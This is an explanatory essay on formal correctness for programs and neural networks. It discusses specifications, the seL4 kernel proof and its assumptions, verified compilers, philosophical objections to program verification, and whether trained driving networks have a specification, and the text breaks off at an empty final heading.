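# What Would Count as a Proof That a Neural Network Is Correct

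## Correctness, specifications and trained networks

In computer science, a program is correct when it does what its specification requires. Programmers mostly check this by running the program on chosen inputs and inspecting the results. Such testing can reveal faults, but it can't establish that there are none, because a serious program has too many possible inputs to test them all. A proof of correctness is a mathematical argument that covers every possible input. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the practice back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1949 that a short program for the factorial function always halts and returns the factorial of its input. Turing proved a small lemma about each instruction in the program, then combined the lemmas.

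A neural network is a program too, though nobody writes its instructions one by one. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. For many tasks, such as recognising a cat in a photograph, no one has written down the right output for every input, so it is unclear what a proof of correctness would compare the network with. It is also unclear whether the proof would be about the training procedure, the network it produces or the product that contains the network.

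### What makes something a specification

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, and its authority over the system matters more than its wording. For example, the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. On its own, this is a definition, which a mathematician can use without a computer. In *Computational Intention*, Turner (2020) sets it beside a short program for Euclid's algorithm, the ancient method of finding such divisors, and describes two attitudes a person might take to the pair.

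A programmer may treat the definition as binding. If the program returns 4 for the numbers 12 and 18, the programmer repairs the program. But suppose somebody finds the same program on a scrap of paper, runs it a few times and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. If it then returns 4 for 12 and 18, the finder gives up the guess and leaves the program alone. The same logical condition links program and definition in both cases, and the only difference is which of them is revised when they disagree. Turner calls the definition a specification in the first case and a theory in the second.

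The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Turner's general criterion that something is a specification when it has been given "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. A model has no such jurisdiction, and people revise it when it does not match the system it describes. The same formula can serve as either, so nobody can tell a specification from a model by reading it. On this account, a formula that a researcher derives by studying a finished network begins as a theory of that network. It becomes a specification only if someone decides that the network is incorrect wherever it does not match the formula.

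Turner admits that the picture is idealised. Engineers revise specifications, for instance when the required system would cost too much or when the text misstates what the client wanted. Specifications also start out as theories of what clients want. Analysts interview clients, draft an account of their demands and correct the draft until it no longer needs changes. The specification becomes a rule for judging the system only after that.

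### Six levels, from intention to execution

A program has several descriptions between a person's wish and a running machine, each more concrete than the one above. The logician Giuseppe Primiero distinguishes six levels of abstraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the top two with a phone app that filters out unwanted calls, and the example extends easily to the other four.

| Level | The call-filtering app |
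|---|---|
| Intention | A phone owner wants to stop nuisance calls from call centres |
| Specification | Keep a list of call-centre numbers and update it every few days; block an incoming call if its number is on the list, and otherwise let it through |
| Algorithm | Keep the list sorted, and look up a number by repeatedly halving the part still to search |
| Source code | That procedure, written out in a language such as Java |
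| Machine code | The processor operations that a compiler produces from the source code |
| Execution | The phone's circuits carrying out those operations when a call arrives |

Implementation is the relation between a description at one level and the more concrete thing that realises it. The sorted list implements the specification, the Java code implements the sorted-list procedure, and so on down to the phone. One description usually has many possible implementations; an unsorted list searched from top to bottom would meet the same specification, only more slowly. Correctness is agreement between an implementation and its specification. It can be assessed at any step of the ladder, because each level sets the standard for those below it. A fault can also enter at any step, and the lower levels will reproduce it even if each correctly implements the one above. It is disputed whether the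 ladder fits a system that people train on data without writing the middle levels themselves.

### Preconditions, postconditions and halting

A proof about a program needs a precise claim. The usual form has a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must hold of the output. Computer scientists write the two around the program in braces and call the result a Hoare triple, after Tony Hoare:

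{ x and y are positive whole numbers } r ← Euclid(x, y) { r is the greatest common divisor of x and y }

Euclid's program divides x by y and keeps the remainder. If the remainder is zero, it returns y. Otherwise it replaces x with y and y with the remainder, and repeats. Starting from 48 and 18, it goes to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, and returns 6.

The triple follows from two facts. Any number that divides both x and y also divides the remainder, and any number that divides both y and the remainder also divides x. So the greatest common divisor stays the same from one round to the next, and when the remainder reaches zero, that divisor is y. This proves partial correctness, meaning that if the program returns an answer, the answer is right. Total correctness also requires that the program halts. It does, because the remainder shrinks on every round and can't fall below zero. Turner's formal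 condition for Euclid's program is that whatever it outputs is the greatest common divisor, so a program that ran forever and output nothing would satisfy it too.

Proving that a neural network halts is rarely the hard part of proving it correct. Albarghouthi points out that in standard designs, the length of the input fixes the number of steps in advance.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking a system against its specification, by proof, testing or both. Validation means checking whether the system, or the specification itself, serves its intended purpose. Suppose a hospital rings its patients through a commercial call centre whose number is on the app's list. The app blocks the hospital's calls, as its specification requires, so it passes verification even though the phone owner misses an appointment as a result.

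A proof that a system meets its specification cannot reveal a mismatch between the specification and what people intended, because the proof uses the specification as its standard of correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that comparing the specification with the intention would require access to the mental states of the people involved. In practice, developers ask those people what they intend, build prototypes and watch what happens.

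Turner distinguishes the program as a mathematical object, about which one can prove theorems, from the physical device that runs it, about which one can only gather evidence. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over whether proofs about programs establish anything about machines.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a function built from many small arithmetic steps. Albarghouthi presents it as a graph of nodes, usually arranged in layers. In a typical layer, each node takes numbers from the nodes before it, multiplies each by a constant called a weight, adds the results and another constant, and often passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without activation functions, any stack of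 layers would reduce to a single linear formula. Because the ReLU bends at zero, a network with enough ReLU nodes can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

A network small enough to study by hand has one input, two ReLU nodes and one output:

N(x) = 1.01·max(0, x) + 0.98·max(0, −x)

An engineer might train N to approximate the absolute value |x|, which is x without any minus sign. The network would compute |x| exactly if both weights were 1, but the training procedure doesn't contain that fact. It has examples, such as the input 1 with the wanted output 1, and a loss, which is a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones.

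Suppose that early in training the weight on max(0, x) is 0.90. For the input 1, the network returns 0.90, and the loss, taken here as the squared error, is 0.01. The training procedure then calculates how a slight change in the weight would affect the loss. The slope is −0.2, so a larger weight would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the procedure raises the weight from 0.90 to 0.92. Many such steps, over many examples, bring both weights close to 1, and the engineer stops when the loss is low enough.

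Large networks learn in the same way, with more weights and more elaborate steps. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, write the general update as

θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ), sₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, B for the current batch of examples, ∇L for the slopes of the loss, and s for whatever the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) stores from earlier steps.

### Three objects a proof might concern

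The training procedure is an ordinary program that people wrote, so it can have an ordinary specification. One reasonable requirement is that the routine for computing derivatives returns the correct values. George and colleagues, who developed TorchLean, a system for building networks inside the proof assistant Lean, proved a theorem of this sort. For the networks it covers, the routine is correct if the derivative rule for each elementary operation is correct. The theorem holds even if the network has learned its task badly.

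The trained network is the fixed function that remains when training stops. In the small example it is N, with its 1.01 and 0.98. Most research on neural network verification concerns this function. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) state the standard problem as deciding, given a precondition P, a postcondition Q and a network f, whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x. A verifier is a program that tries to find a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or to establish that none exists.

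The deployed system is the trained network together with its sensors, the surrounding software, the hardware and the setting in which people use it. Cordeiro and colleagues write the software side as s(u ∘ f ∘ e). The function e turns a picture or a measurement into a list of numbers, f is the network, u turns the network's numbers back into something meaningful, and s is the larger program that uses the answer. To prove a property of the whole, they would prove three lemmas:

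- The network f has some property Ξ.
- Any network with property Ξ, once placed between e and u, gives a component with some property Φ.
- Any component with property Φ makes the larger program satisfy its own requirement.

Verifiers usually address only the first lemma, and even then the network they check can differ from the one deployed. They generally read a copy of the network exported to ONNX, a common file format, and Cordeiro and colleagues observe that most publications assume that results about the copy also hold for the original. Many verifiers also treat the weights and inputs as exact real numbers, while chips round. With rounding, the order of additions can change the result, and ONNX doesn't specify that order. For reasons like these, George and colleagues warn that a property can be proved of one object while the deployed system executes another.

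### Three claims about a small network

N is a simple example of how a network's correctness depends on which claim is made about it. The strongest claim, that N equals |x|, is false because N(1) is 1.01.

A weaker claim allows some error and limits the inputs:

{ −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 } r ← N(x) { r differs from |x| by at most 0.02 }

The proof has two cases, one for each side of the bend in the ReLU. If x is zero or positive, the second term of N vanishes, N(x) is 1.01x, and the error is 0.01x, which is at most 0.01. If x is negative, the first term vanishes, N(x) is 0.98·|x|, and the error is 0.02·|x|, which is at most 0.02. Both bounds depend on the precondition, since at x = −2 the network returns 1.96 and the error is 0.04.

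One can also claim, without any precondition, that N is never negative. Neither max(0, x) nor max(0, −x) is ever below zero, and both weights are positive, so the sum can't be negative for any real x. This claim covers infinitely more inputs than the one about errors, but it constrains the network much less, since a network that returned 0 for every input would also satisfy it. It is a property, meaning a partial specification that sets one condition on behaviour without fixing the right output.

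The proof above treats N as a function on the real numbers. It does not cover the training procedure, which might have stopped at other weights if the examples had come in a different order. It also does not automatically apply to N as stored on a computer. Many programs store numbers in a 64-bit format that cannot represent 0.98 exactly, and the nearest number it can represent is smaller by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. A network stored in that format therefore misses |x| at x = −1 by very slightly more than 0.02, so the claim proved above is, strictly speaking, false for it. This discrepancy is harmless, and raising the allowed error to 0.021 would cover it. In a large network, however, rounding errors pass through many layers, and their effect is harder to bound.

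### When there is no formula to compare with

Every claim about N's accuracy relied on the expression |x|, which defines the right answer for each input independently of the network. We have no comparable expression for "there is a pedestrian in this picture." Albarghouthi calls a proof of full functional correctness unrealistic for such tasks, arguing that people turn to deep learning for image recognition and translation because they can't capture mathematically what the tasks involve. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) attributes part of the problem in safety engineering to vocabulary. An engineer may want to write a logical condition on pedestrians, but the network's input is an array of pixel values, and formal logic has no ready-made terms that connect the two.

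Partial specifications are still possible. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the road-vehicle safety standard, raises the possibility that recognising a pedestrian is inherently impossible to specify, but it also gives an example of a condition that software can check. If pedestrians must be less than nine feet tall, the software can discard any detection that breaks this limit. This filter removes some false alarms but does not help with pedestrians the network misses.

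If engineers can describe how a network's inputs arise, they can write a specification much like the formula |x|. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) studies a network that estimates a camera's offset and viewing angle from an image. The specification consists of the possible states of the scene and the process that turns each state into an image, so every image comes with a true answer. The proof bounds the network's error on all of these images, much as the two-case argument does for N between −1 and 1. It does not cover images that the described process could not produce.

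*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) instead uses a second trained network in place of the missing definition. A requirement can then refer to whatever the second network recognises, and a verifier can check the driving network against that requirement. The method depends on an adequate second network, which the paper recommends training on different data so that the two networks don't share systematic errors. By Turner's criterion, the second network can serve as a specification if people give it that authority, but validation is still needed to establish whether it identifies pedestrians as people do.

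## A proved operating-system kernel and the dispute over what program proofs show

In 1969 Tony Hoare suggested that proofs might one day let people predict a program's behavior with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics", as quoted in an article in Communications of the ACM. They would have to prove the program, its compiler and its hardware correct. The operating-system kernel seL4 is one of the closest approaches to this so far.

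The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a single fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so its designers moved as much as they could out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. In 2009 it consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) a machine-checked proof that the C code does what its specification requires. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

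### From the specification to the C code

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states the effect of every request a program can make, but not how the kernel produces it. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. To produce it, the team wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it automatically into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which people construct proofs and the computer checks each step. The third description is the C code, which the team wrote by hand for speed and then read into Isabelle along with a formal account of what C statements mean.

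One description refines another if the second allows everything the first can do. Suppose an abstract specification lets a kernel give the processor to any program that is ready to run, and the C code always picks the one that has waited longest. The code refines the specification because it only settles a choice that the specification left open. If the code could pick a program that wasn't ready, it would not refine the specification. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

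For each of these proofs, the team first defined a relation R between concrete states, such as the contents of the C program's memory, and the abstract states they represent. They then showed that whenever R relates a concrete state to an abstract one, the abstract description has a matching step for every state that a concrete step could lead to, and R holds again afterward. Since this works for every step, it works for runs of any length. The model lets programs outside the kernel make any change to the memory they have access to, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs as well as well-behaved ones.

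Most of the labour went into proving over 150 invariants, which are conditions that hold before and after every kernel call. This took about 80% of the effort on the first refinement. In a doubly linked list, for example, each entry points to the next one and the next one points back. Adding an entry briefly breaks this pattern, so the team had to show that the kernel always restores it and that no other kernel operation damages the list.

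| Description of the kernel | Lines in Isabelle | Lines of proof linking it to the description above |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | |
| Executable specification | 13,000 | 110,000 |
| C code | 15,000 | 55,000 |

With libraries and other supporting material, the proof came to 200,000 lines. It took about 20 person-years, 11 of them spent on work specific to seL4. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

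Because of the proof, any property proved of the abstract specification as a Hoare triple also holds of the C code. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel also never crashes, enters an infinite loop or mishandles a malformed request. The proof also improved the code. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects before the C proof began in earnest, and the team found another 144 during the proof.

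### The binary and the trusted base

The 2009 theorem covered the kernel only down to its C code, so anyone relying on it also had to trust the compiler. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe two ways of removing that dependence. They first tried CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, and the proved kernel crashed when they ran it. The developers had relied on how their previous compiler, GCC, behaved when they wrote instructions for the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one file. Neither proof covered the linker. This was easy to fix, but the developers had also deliberately written parts of seL4 to turn integers into memory addresses, which the C standard does not define. CompCert translated this code as they wanted, but its theorem seemed to cover only programs that follow the standard.

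The team then checked the output of GCC directly. Their tools used a formal model of the ARM processor to derive a logical description of each function in the compiled file. Automatic solvers searched for a proof that this description refined the C version. At a moderate level of optimisation, they found proofs for all the functions in the original proof except those that the 2009 theorem had assumed to be correct. At a higher level, they found proofs for 214 of 266 functions. By then the proofs and specifications ran to 480,000 lines.

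Whatever a proof still takes for granted is its trusted base. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the following:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody runs it outside its operating conditions.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation buffer correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
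- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The team proved conditions that justify this, but Isabelle could not check that they had thought of every condition.
- No device writes directly to memory in a way that damages the kernel.

The proof that seL4 keeps secrets also does not cover information that leaks through timing. All the seL4 proofs depend on higher-order logic being consistent and on Isabelle having checked them correctly.

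These assumptions can fail on real equipment. Klein and colleagues observed a development board that often produced interrupts (signals from devices that need a response from the processor) that were impossible under the formal model. Under that model, code for handling such interrupts could never run and could be deleted, but it served a purpose on that board.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in the more than 15 years since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The project is reporting on its own product, and 10,000 lines is a small program by industrial standards. Still, the defects were where one would expect them from the list of assumptions.

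### A proved search routine that overflowed

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the value. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, and then tested it. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006) explained in *Extra, Extra* that the routine was wrong. Bloch had made the same mistake in Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

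The fault is in the line that finds the middle:

mid = (low + high) / 2

With mathematical integers, this formula always gives a number between low and high. But a Java int has 32 bits and can't exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,300,000,000, their sum exceeds that limit and wraps around to −1,794,967,296. Half of that is −897,483,648, and the program stops with an error because no list has an entry at a negative position.

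The failure occurs only with lists of about a billion entries or more, a size nobody had in mind in the 1980s. Computing low + (high − low) / 2 avoids it, because no intermediate result exceeds high. Bloch's repair for C and C++ was also faulty. In 2008 a reader, Antoine Trux, pointed out that the C standard leaves the result undefined when the sum of two signed integers overflows.

Bloch concluded that proving a program correct isn't enough and that it must also be tested. But Bentley had tested his routine, and the tests missed the fault because none of them used a large enough list. A proof about 32-bit integers would have exposed it, because the proof would have required the precondition that low + high is at most 2³¹ − 1. Bentley's reasoning was sound for ideal integers, but the computer used 32-bit ones. The small network in the previous section had the same problem when a computer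 rounded its weights, though the result was harmless.

### Random tests of a proved compiler

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested verified software on a large scale while looking for bugs in compilers. Their paper, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describes Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs, each with exactly one correct meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled versions. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once.

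CompCert was among them. It miscompiled the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The part in brackets is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and should give 1, but the compiled program returned 0. This bug and five like it were in a part of CompCert that its developers had not verified, the front end, which reads the source program.

Two of the errors came from the specification that the proof relied on rather than from unproved code. In both cases, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits available. The compiler's formal description of the processor left out this limit because the developers expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject such numbers. The assembler did reject them, so no wrong program resulted. But a more careful proof from the same specification would not have revealed the fault.

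After the repairs, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert without finding another case of wrong code. They found no errors in its middle stages, where every other compiler they tested had them. The compiler could still stop without producing any code. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a developer credits Csmith with finding missing cases that made a later version halt with an internal error. A proof of partial correctness does not rule out such failures.

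A long search without failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that after Csmith had stopped finding bugs in two widely used compilers, other methods found many more. Any generator leaves out some kinds of program, so a lack of failures partly reflects which programs it generates. The comparison between compilers is harder to dismiss, since the same generator found errors in the middle stages of all the others.

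### Proofs that nobody reads

Thirty years before seL4, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. Their argument starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Mathematicians share a proof with colleagues, who read it, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. In doing so they find mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours suffice for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

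De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs get no such treatment because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into a verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. Nobody would read it, so people could only accept it on faith or reject it. Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can go through it and take it in as a whole, and seL4's proof, at 200,000 lines, is far too long for that.

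Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord answered this objection in *Computers, Justification, and Mathematical Knowledge* (2007) by separating the search for a proof from the checking of it. A large, unreliable program can search for the proof, as long as it writes the proof out in full. A small, fixed program can then check that every line follows by a permitted rule. People need to trust only the checker, which is short enough to read and can be reused for every proof. Their example was a 2005 machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem. Isabelle follows this design and can also export its proofs for a separate checker.

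The checker leaves people less to read, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem states something worth knowing. For seL4, this means studying 4,900 lines of specification and a list of assumptions. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described can work on texts of that size. A reply to their paper on a system-safety mailing list, under the heading *Fetzer*, also accepts that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but says this is little cause for worry.

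Some of their other predictions have fared badly. They wrote that for a real program "the message will never read 'VERIFIED'", and that a proof would be useless as soon as somebody changed a line. The seL4 team kept its proofs up to date through almost a decade of changes, and a computer rechecked them each time. However, the team designed the kernel to be provable. The verified version runs on one processor with interrupts mostly switched off, and the project has found defects in the unverified multiprocessor version. One small kernel does not show that people could do the same for a billing system with constantly changing requirements.

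De Millo and colleagues argued more convincingly that a proof is a useful check only if the specification and the program have independent origins. In practice, developers who run into trouble revise each in light of the other. This happened with seL4, where the first refinement led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half the changes related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. These revisions don't make the final theorem less true, but they make agreement between the two texts weaker evidence that either matches what people originally wanted.

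Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to the paper in a letter to the editor the same year, later wrote that it contained excellent observations but set up a false choice. It contrasted sensible engineers who ignore verification with the most naive advocates of verification, and left out everyone in between.

### Models and the world

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith raised a different difficulty in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). A program acts on a model of the world, he argued, and any model leaves things out. A correctness proof relates the program to a specification written in terms of that model. In October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. If the designers left the moon out of their model, the program can meet its specification and still raise a false alarm.

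The seL4 team accepts this. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody can fully prove that they built the right system, because "the right system" is not a formal concept. They could narrow the gap by proving further properties that people recognise as desirable, such as that one application can't change another's data without permission. A person can judge such a statement more easily than the full specification.

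How serious Smith's objection is depends on what the specification describes. Most of seL4's specification describes the computer itself, specifying which program may use which part of memory and what happens after each request. Engineers built these things and know them in detail. A missile-warning specification also has to describe what can appear in the sky, which engineers know less completely.

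### Programs as physical things

James Fetzer, a philosopher of science, went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). Like Turner, he distinguished the program as a mathematical object from the machine that runs it. He argued that we can learn how a machine behaves only by observing it, so no deduction can guarantee what a running program will do. Peter Ladkin summarized Fetzer's position as the claim that program verification is impossible, in a message quoted in Littlewood's *Fetzer* (2019).

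In 2025 Paulson, who created Isabelle, replied in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* by comparing program proofs to theoretical physics. Physicists prove theorems about mathematical models of planets and black holes and use them to predict how real ones will behave. The models might be wrong, but nobody calls theoretical physics a category error. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers don't claim this, and they run hundreds of tests on every code change. Some tests cover code that the proofs assume is correct, and others check that the specification matches what the developers intended.

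Paulson's comparison undermines the inference from "no guarantee" to "no use". It does not refute Fetzer's premise, because confidence in a physical prediction also comes from observation. Paulson adds that testing has a weakness too. A driver can judge from a short trip how a car will handle a hill, but a program may be like a car that drives beautifully and explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. A proof covers such a case if the model includes it.

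In *A Vindication of Program Verification* (2015), Bringsjord called Fetzer's argument self-refuting and compared him to a person who uses a rule of inference to argue that the same rule is invalid. If unreliable physical causes are enough to disqualify a proof about programs, they also threaten Fetzer's reasoning, which he worked out with a physical brain. This is a fair reply to the claim that verification is impossible even in theory, but it doesn't guarantee how a particular computer will behave. The seL4 developers acknowledge that a cosmic ray could change a value in memory and invalidate the theorem's predictions.

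### A conditional claim

What survives these objections is a claim of this form:

if A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ all hold, then everything the program does is something its specification allows

The A's are the trusted base. The proof shows that the second half of the sentence follows from the first. Engineers have to support the first half by other means, such as testing the processor model against real chips, and people have to decide whether the specification in the second half describes what they want. If an assumption is false, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the actual machine.

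In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick, a member of the seL4 team, lists some of the mistakes people can make when they are told only that seL4 is "verified". Someone who has downloaded seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only some configurations. A system built on a verified kernel can also still be insecure. The theorem that seL4 protects one component's data from another applies only if the second component has no permission to write to the first, and the kernel will carry out a configuration that grants that permission.

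## A driving system trained on curated data: where its specification lies

The seL4 developers had a written specification, and when it disagreed with the C code they could look for the faulty clause or the faulty line. Suppose a company is testing a self-driving car whose camera network keeps missing children on scooters at dusk. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), a research group's post on such faults, explains that a network has no line at which a debugger could stop, because the cause lies somewhere among all the weights. So the engineers change the data. They collect several thousand pictures of scooters in poor light, pay people to outline the children, and retrain the network with the same training program.

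In *From Coding To Curing* (2023), the philosophers Nicola Angius and Alessio Plebe call this kind of work "curing", in contrast to coding, and illustrate it with autonomous vehicles. They argue that what a trained network does depends much more on how people curated its data than on the algorithm. They also argue that the network isn't an implementation on any account that ties a system's function to its designers' intentions. Finally, they hold that nobody can judge such a network correct or incorrect, and that one can only ask whether it is experimentally valid, roughly as one would ask of a scientific simulation. If they are right, the car's network has no correctness to prove. Each claim is partly right but too strong.

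### What the data leave open

The same training program can produce a cat recogniser from pictures of cats and a pedestrian detector from pictures of streets. The program contains nothing specific to cats or pedestrians, so in that sense the function comes from the data.

But a set of examples doesn't determine a function. Suppose an engineer trains the small network N from the first section on just two examples, the inputs 1 and −1, each with the wanted output 1. The absolute value |x|, the square x² and a function that always returns 1 all fit both examples, but for the input 3 they return 3, 9 and 1. If N fits both examples exactly, it computes |x|, because an engineer chose a form for it that allows only two straight lines that meet at zero. With another architecture, the same examples could have led to either of the other functions.

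The same holds for large networks. *Bias and Miscomputation* (Manganini, 2026) cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that all classification learning algorithms do equally well on new inputs when averaged over every possible dataset. Manganini takes this to mean that prediction errors are inevitable. The theorem also implies that an algorithm can do well on unfamiliar streets only if its assumptions suit streets, and those assumptions come from its designers.

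The trained network also depends partly on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on the standard test, but their accuracies varied much more on altered images, such as pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks that perform equally well on data like the training data but differently on other data. They also found examples in medical imaging and language processing. The car company could therefore retrain its network on the same data with the same code and get one that has the same test score but drives differently in fog.

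Angius and Plebe are right that engineers do much of their work on the data, since changing the data is often the easiest way to change what a network does. But that doesn't mean the data contain the function.

### Whether a trained network implements anything

Philosophers who tie function to intention hold that an artefact's function is whatever its designers meant it to do, so one finds out what a microwave oven is for by asking its engineers. This alone would give a perpetual-motion machine the function of moving perpetually, so more careful versions also require the designers to have good reasons to believe the artefact can do its job. A program's specification records what its designers want. In *Central Themes and Open Questions in the Philosophy of Computer Science*, Angius and Symons summarise Turner's view that an artefact counts as an implementation because a specification has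 jurisdiction over it.

A network's designers know little about how it works. Hurshman (2024) argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* that they therefore lack the beliefs that the intention-based account requires. Hurshman turns instead to an evolutionary account, on which an artefact's function is the effect that led people to keep it and make more of its kind. People keep making chairs because they can sit on them. Similarly, training, validation and deployment preserve what works in a network that began with random weights.

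This suits the way networks come about, but it is often unclear which effect the training preserved. Manganini describes a classifier that learned to tell wolves from dogs using photographs in which the wolves often stood in snow. An explanation technique called LIME showed that the classifier relied on the background. Training had kept whatever separated the two sets of pictures, and the snow separated them about as well as the wolves themselves did. Its users would still say that the classifier is for recognising wolves and does this badly.

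*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) defends intentions on grounds of this sort. If people design, deploy or use a system to do something, it has that "deployment function", whatever task it was trained on. A component gets its function from what it contributes to the system's deployment function. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these structures, but the minerals have the function of forming them because the Romans wanted concrete that would survive the sea. In the same way, a group of nodes in the car's network might have the function of detecting brake lights even if no engineer has noticed it.

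This is a good answer to the charge that opacity deprives a network of any function, but it doesn't provide a specification. The Romans could check whether a harbour wall was still standing, whereas "drive safely" doesn't specify how much room to give a cyclist. The answer also doesn't resolve Hurshman's practical worry that when nobody knows how a system works, its past success is weak evidence of how it will perform in a new setting.

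Manganini uses Primiero's levels, which run from specification to execution, to identify what the trained network lacks. The training procedure is a conventional program and has all of them. The trained network has the lower levels but no functional specification of its own, because its behaviour is the output of another program.

The lower levels are enough to make the driving system an implementation of a mathematical function. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* describes learned systems as implementing functions that an optimisation procedure has fitted to data. Once training stops, the architecture and weights define one such function exactly. The file in the car and the chip that runs it implement that function, and they can do it wrongly, for example by rounding too coarsely. The ladder lacks a statement of which function the weights ought to have defined.

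Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher, goes further in *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering* (2020). He compares a learned model to a set of requirements that people have drawn from data, so evaluating the model means validating it, or checking that it suits its purpose. Turner's test, which looks at what people revise when two things disagree, supports half of this view. If the copy of the network in the car gives different answers from the network the engineers trained, they repair the copy, so the trained network is a specification for the copy. But if the network reports an empty road when there is a child on it, they retrain the network, so it is only a theory about the street.

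### The loss and the dataset

The same test applies to any other candidate for the network's specification. The loss looks promising because people write it down before training, and training changes the weights to reduce it.

Suppose the company has 1,000 street images, ten of which contain a pedestrian, and a loss that counts wrong answers. A network that always reports an empty street makes 10 errors. Another network finds all ten pedestrians but raises 20 false alarms, so it makes 20 errors and ranks as the worse of the two. (Engineers train on smoother formulas, but these can have the same problem.) Engineers would reject this ranking and change the loss, perhaps by counting each missed pedestrian as five errors. The first network would then score 50 and the second 20, which reverses the order. The factor of five reflects somebody's judgement about how much worse it is to hit a person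 than to brake for nothing, and engineers revise the loss when it disagrees with that judgement.

A loss also ranks networks but doesn't determine which are correct, unless correctness requires a loss of zero. It does belong to the specification of the training procedure, which has to handle it properly. Manganini gives the example of an engineer who combines binary cross-entropy loss with a ReLU in the last layer. This is a conventional bug in a program that people wrote, because the loss takes the logarithm of a number that should be a probability, while a ReLU can return 0, which has no logarithm, or 7, which isn't a probability.

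If the dataset were the specification, requiring a particular answer for each of its images, a program that stored all the images and looked up their labels would satisfy it perfectly. That program would be useless in traffic, where the camera hardly ever captures the same image twice. Engineers also often stop training before the network fits every example, because a closer fit may only reproduce accidents of the sample. In doing so, they deliberately accept a network that violates this specification.

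Sometimes no network could satisfy the specification. If a hundred people waiting at a kerb look the same to the camera, and 70 step into the road while 30 stay, the best single prediction, that the person will step out, is wrong 30 times. Manganini describes this Bayes error as the lowest error that any classifier could achieve in principle, and it comes from factors that the input doesn't record. If some of these people are labelled "steps out" and others "waits", the labels contradict each other. The engineers could have the network output a probability instead, and the correct output would be 0.7, but no single label contains that number.

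### A mislabelled image

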